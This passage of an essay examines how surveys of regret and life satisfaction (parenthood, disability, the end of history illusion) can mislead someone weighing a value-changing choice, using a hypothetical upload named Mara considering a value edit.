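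One of Ivanski's proposals is to help regretful parents make parenthood part of how they see themselves, which might well make them happier. Uploads could do the same with a second edit. That would lower the regret rate without making the original decision any wiser. The dissertation's title also shows that love doesn't guarantee approval, since its full version comes from a parent who loves the children but would never have chosen to have them.

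### Who answers, and what they want to believe

A regret rate describes people who made the choice, most of whom made it because they expected to like the result. Suppose that 800 out of 1,000 people want children and 200 are reluctant, and that 5% of the first group and 40% of the second would regret having a child. If everyone in the first group has children but only 50 of the reluctant people do, a survey will find 60 regretful parents out of 850, or about 7%. A reluctant person who reads this figure and decides to have a child faces a 40% risk of regret.

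These numbers are invented, but in Ivanski's survey, parents who remembered not wanting children did tend to have more regrets. This finding is hard to interpret because it relies on the parents' memories. A regretful parent may exaggerate how reluctant she was, and a contented one may forget having had doubts.

The wish to justify a past choice probably lowers the figures as well. Parents can't undo having a child, and admitting regret is painful and socially risky. One mother whom Ivanski quotes from earlier research said her friends silenced her when she tried to tell them. Anonymous surveys reduce the fear of being judged, but not the wish to believe that one chose well. Exhaustion can raise the figures, if someone answers after a terrible night and would answer differently a month later. There is no agreed way to correct for these effects, so a figure of 6% or 10% is only a rough guide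 to how many parents think they made a mistake.

Even if people who changed their values answered a survey honestly, their answers couldn't show that they had chosen correctly. Ivanski cites research that found no significant difference in regret between parents and people who had chosen not to have children. If most people in both groups approve of what they did, an undecided person can't use that approval to decide which group to join. It may show only that each group's values match its life, which is the problem with choosing something because "I'll be glad I did it".

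### Ratings of life with illness or disability

Healthy people tend to expect life with a serious illness or disability to be much worse than people living with one say it is. This is one of the best-known examples of people approving of a life that others dread. It seems to support trusting those who have experienced the change, though that depends on why the ratings differ.

A man who can no longer walk might rate his life at 7 out of 10, while his neighbours guess that they would rate theirs at 4 in his position. The gap may exist because his values have changed, so that he cares less about hiking and more about long conversations. He may instead be comparing his life with those of other patients on his ward. Or he may have adapted, by learning to use a wheelchair well and moving to a flat with a lift. His neighbours may also have forecast badly, because they thought about the stairs and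 forgot that they would still have their work, friends and dinner.

If adaptation or bad forecasting explains the gap, the neighbours should raise their estimate, because they have learned something about a life they can judge by their existing values. They have much less reason to raise it if he is using the scale differently. If his values have changed, his 7 is like the edited Mara's 10, and the neighbours would first have to decide whether his new values should count for them.

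More questions would help separate these cases. Researchers could ask the man to rate his old life as well as his current one. If he gives his old life a 9, he probably still values much of what he lost. If he gives it a 7 as well, he may have stopped caring about what he lost, or he may have forgotten how much he enjoyed it. Researchers could also ask him to describe a life he would rate at 4, which would show whether he and his neighbours mean the same thing by the numbers. The survey would still miss anyone who had died or was too ill to answer.

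### How much people expect to change

When Mara declines the edit in her table, she assumes that she will keep her present values and go on rating her life at 5. *The end of history illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) suggests that people are bad at this kind of prediction. The study surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. Participants reported how much they had changed in the past ten years, predicted how much they would change in the next ten, or did both. People of all ages thought they had changed a lot but would change relatively little from then on.

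Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study relied on people's memories of change instead of measuring it directly. A forty-year-old may say she has changed enormously since thirty because she now leaves parties at ten, though she would happily stay if she had a babysitter. Her circumstances would have changed rather than her values. She may also be judging her younger self by a stricter standard than she used at the time. If people exaggerate how much they changed in the past, their predictions of modest change in the future could be right.

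Busseri and Harris (2020) later tested the idea in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, using a long-running study that had questioned Americans three times, about nine years apart. Participants rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and predicted their rating in ten years' time. Of 2,390 people, 36% expected too little change, 38% were about right and 26% expected too much. Busseri and Harris conclude that the illusion affects only a minority.

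Quoidbach and colleagues had replied to an earlier version of this argument by looking at the average size of the changes, whatever their direction. When Busseri and Harris repeated that analysis, people's ratings had changed by 0.97 points on average, against a predicted 0.82, so people did underestimate change by this measure. But if one person goes from 7 to 9 and another from 7 to 5, the average size of the change is 2 points even though the group's average satisfaction hasn't moved. When they took direction into account, Busseri and Harris found that people in their thirties, forties and fifties had expected too much improvement, and people in their seventies too much decline.

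A gap of 0.15 points is small enough that careless answers could explain much of it. Someone whose satisfaction never changes may circle 7 in one survey and 8 nine years later, which counts as a change of 1 point. Carelessness affects her prediction less, because she gives it in the same sitting as her current rating and can easily keep the two consistent. Satisfaction also isn't a value. A person who loses her job can become much less satisfied while still caring about the same things.

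The finding about values therefore depends mostly on memory, although Vecchione's study confirms that young adults' values change to some extent. Mara should probably put less trust in the 5 she expects from an unedited life, because the next thirty years of ordinary living don't come with a specification she can read, as the edit does.

### What records of edited uploads could add

Uploads could collect much better data than these surveys provide. Suppose a thousand uploads asked for Mara's edit, and a lottery decided which half received it at once and which half waited a year. Everyone in both halves would have wanted the edit, so differences between the halves after a year would be due to the edit rather than to the kind of person who asks for one. Researchers could measure how far each person's concern for her friends had fallen, how often she still spoke to them, and whether anything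 outside the specification had changed. Mara could use the results to set better credences about how good the edited life would be by her present values, if she took into account how closely the participants resembled her.

Researchers surveying uploads would need to keep track of people who reversed their edits, as Bardi's team would have had to do with the Poles who went home. Imagine that 1,000 uploads take an edit, 200 later have their old values restored, and 24 of the remaining 800 say they regret it. A survey of only those who kept the edit would report a regret rate of 3%. If the 200 had gone back because they regretted the edit, the true rate would be 22%. Anyone restored from a copy saved before the edit would not remember why she had reversed it.

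The lottery wouldn't remove approval caused by the edit, so a low regret rate would mainly mean that the edit rarely made people miserable by their new standards. The lottery also wouldn't put the two groups' ratings on a common scale.

Records of one edit would also be of little use in predicting the effects of a very different one. Human values seem to change together. *The structure of intraindividual value change* found in four studies that when one value became more important to a person, compatible values became slightly more important and conflicting ones less so. An edit could strengthen a single value and leave the others unchanged, or add a value no human has had, and no survey of migrants or parents covers either case. If 300 uploads had taken an edit and none regretted it, Mara could be fairly confident that the regret rate for people like them was below about 1%, but if nobody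 had taken it, she would have no records to rule out any rate from 0 to 100%.
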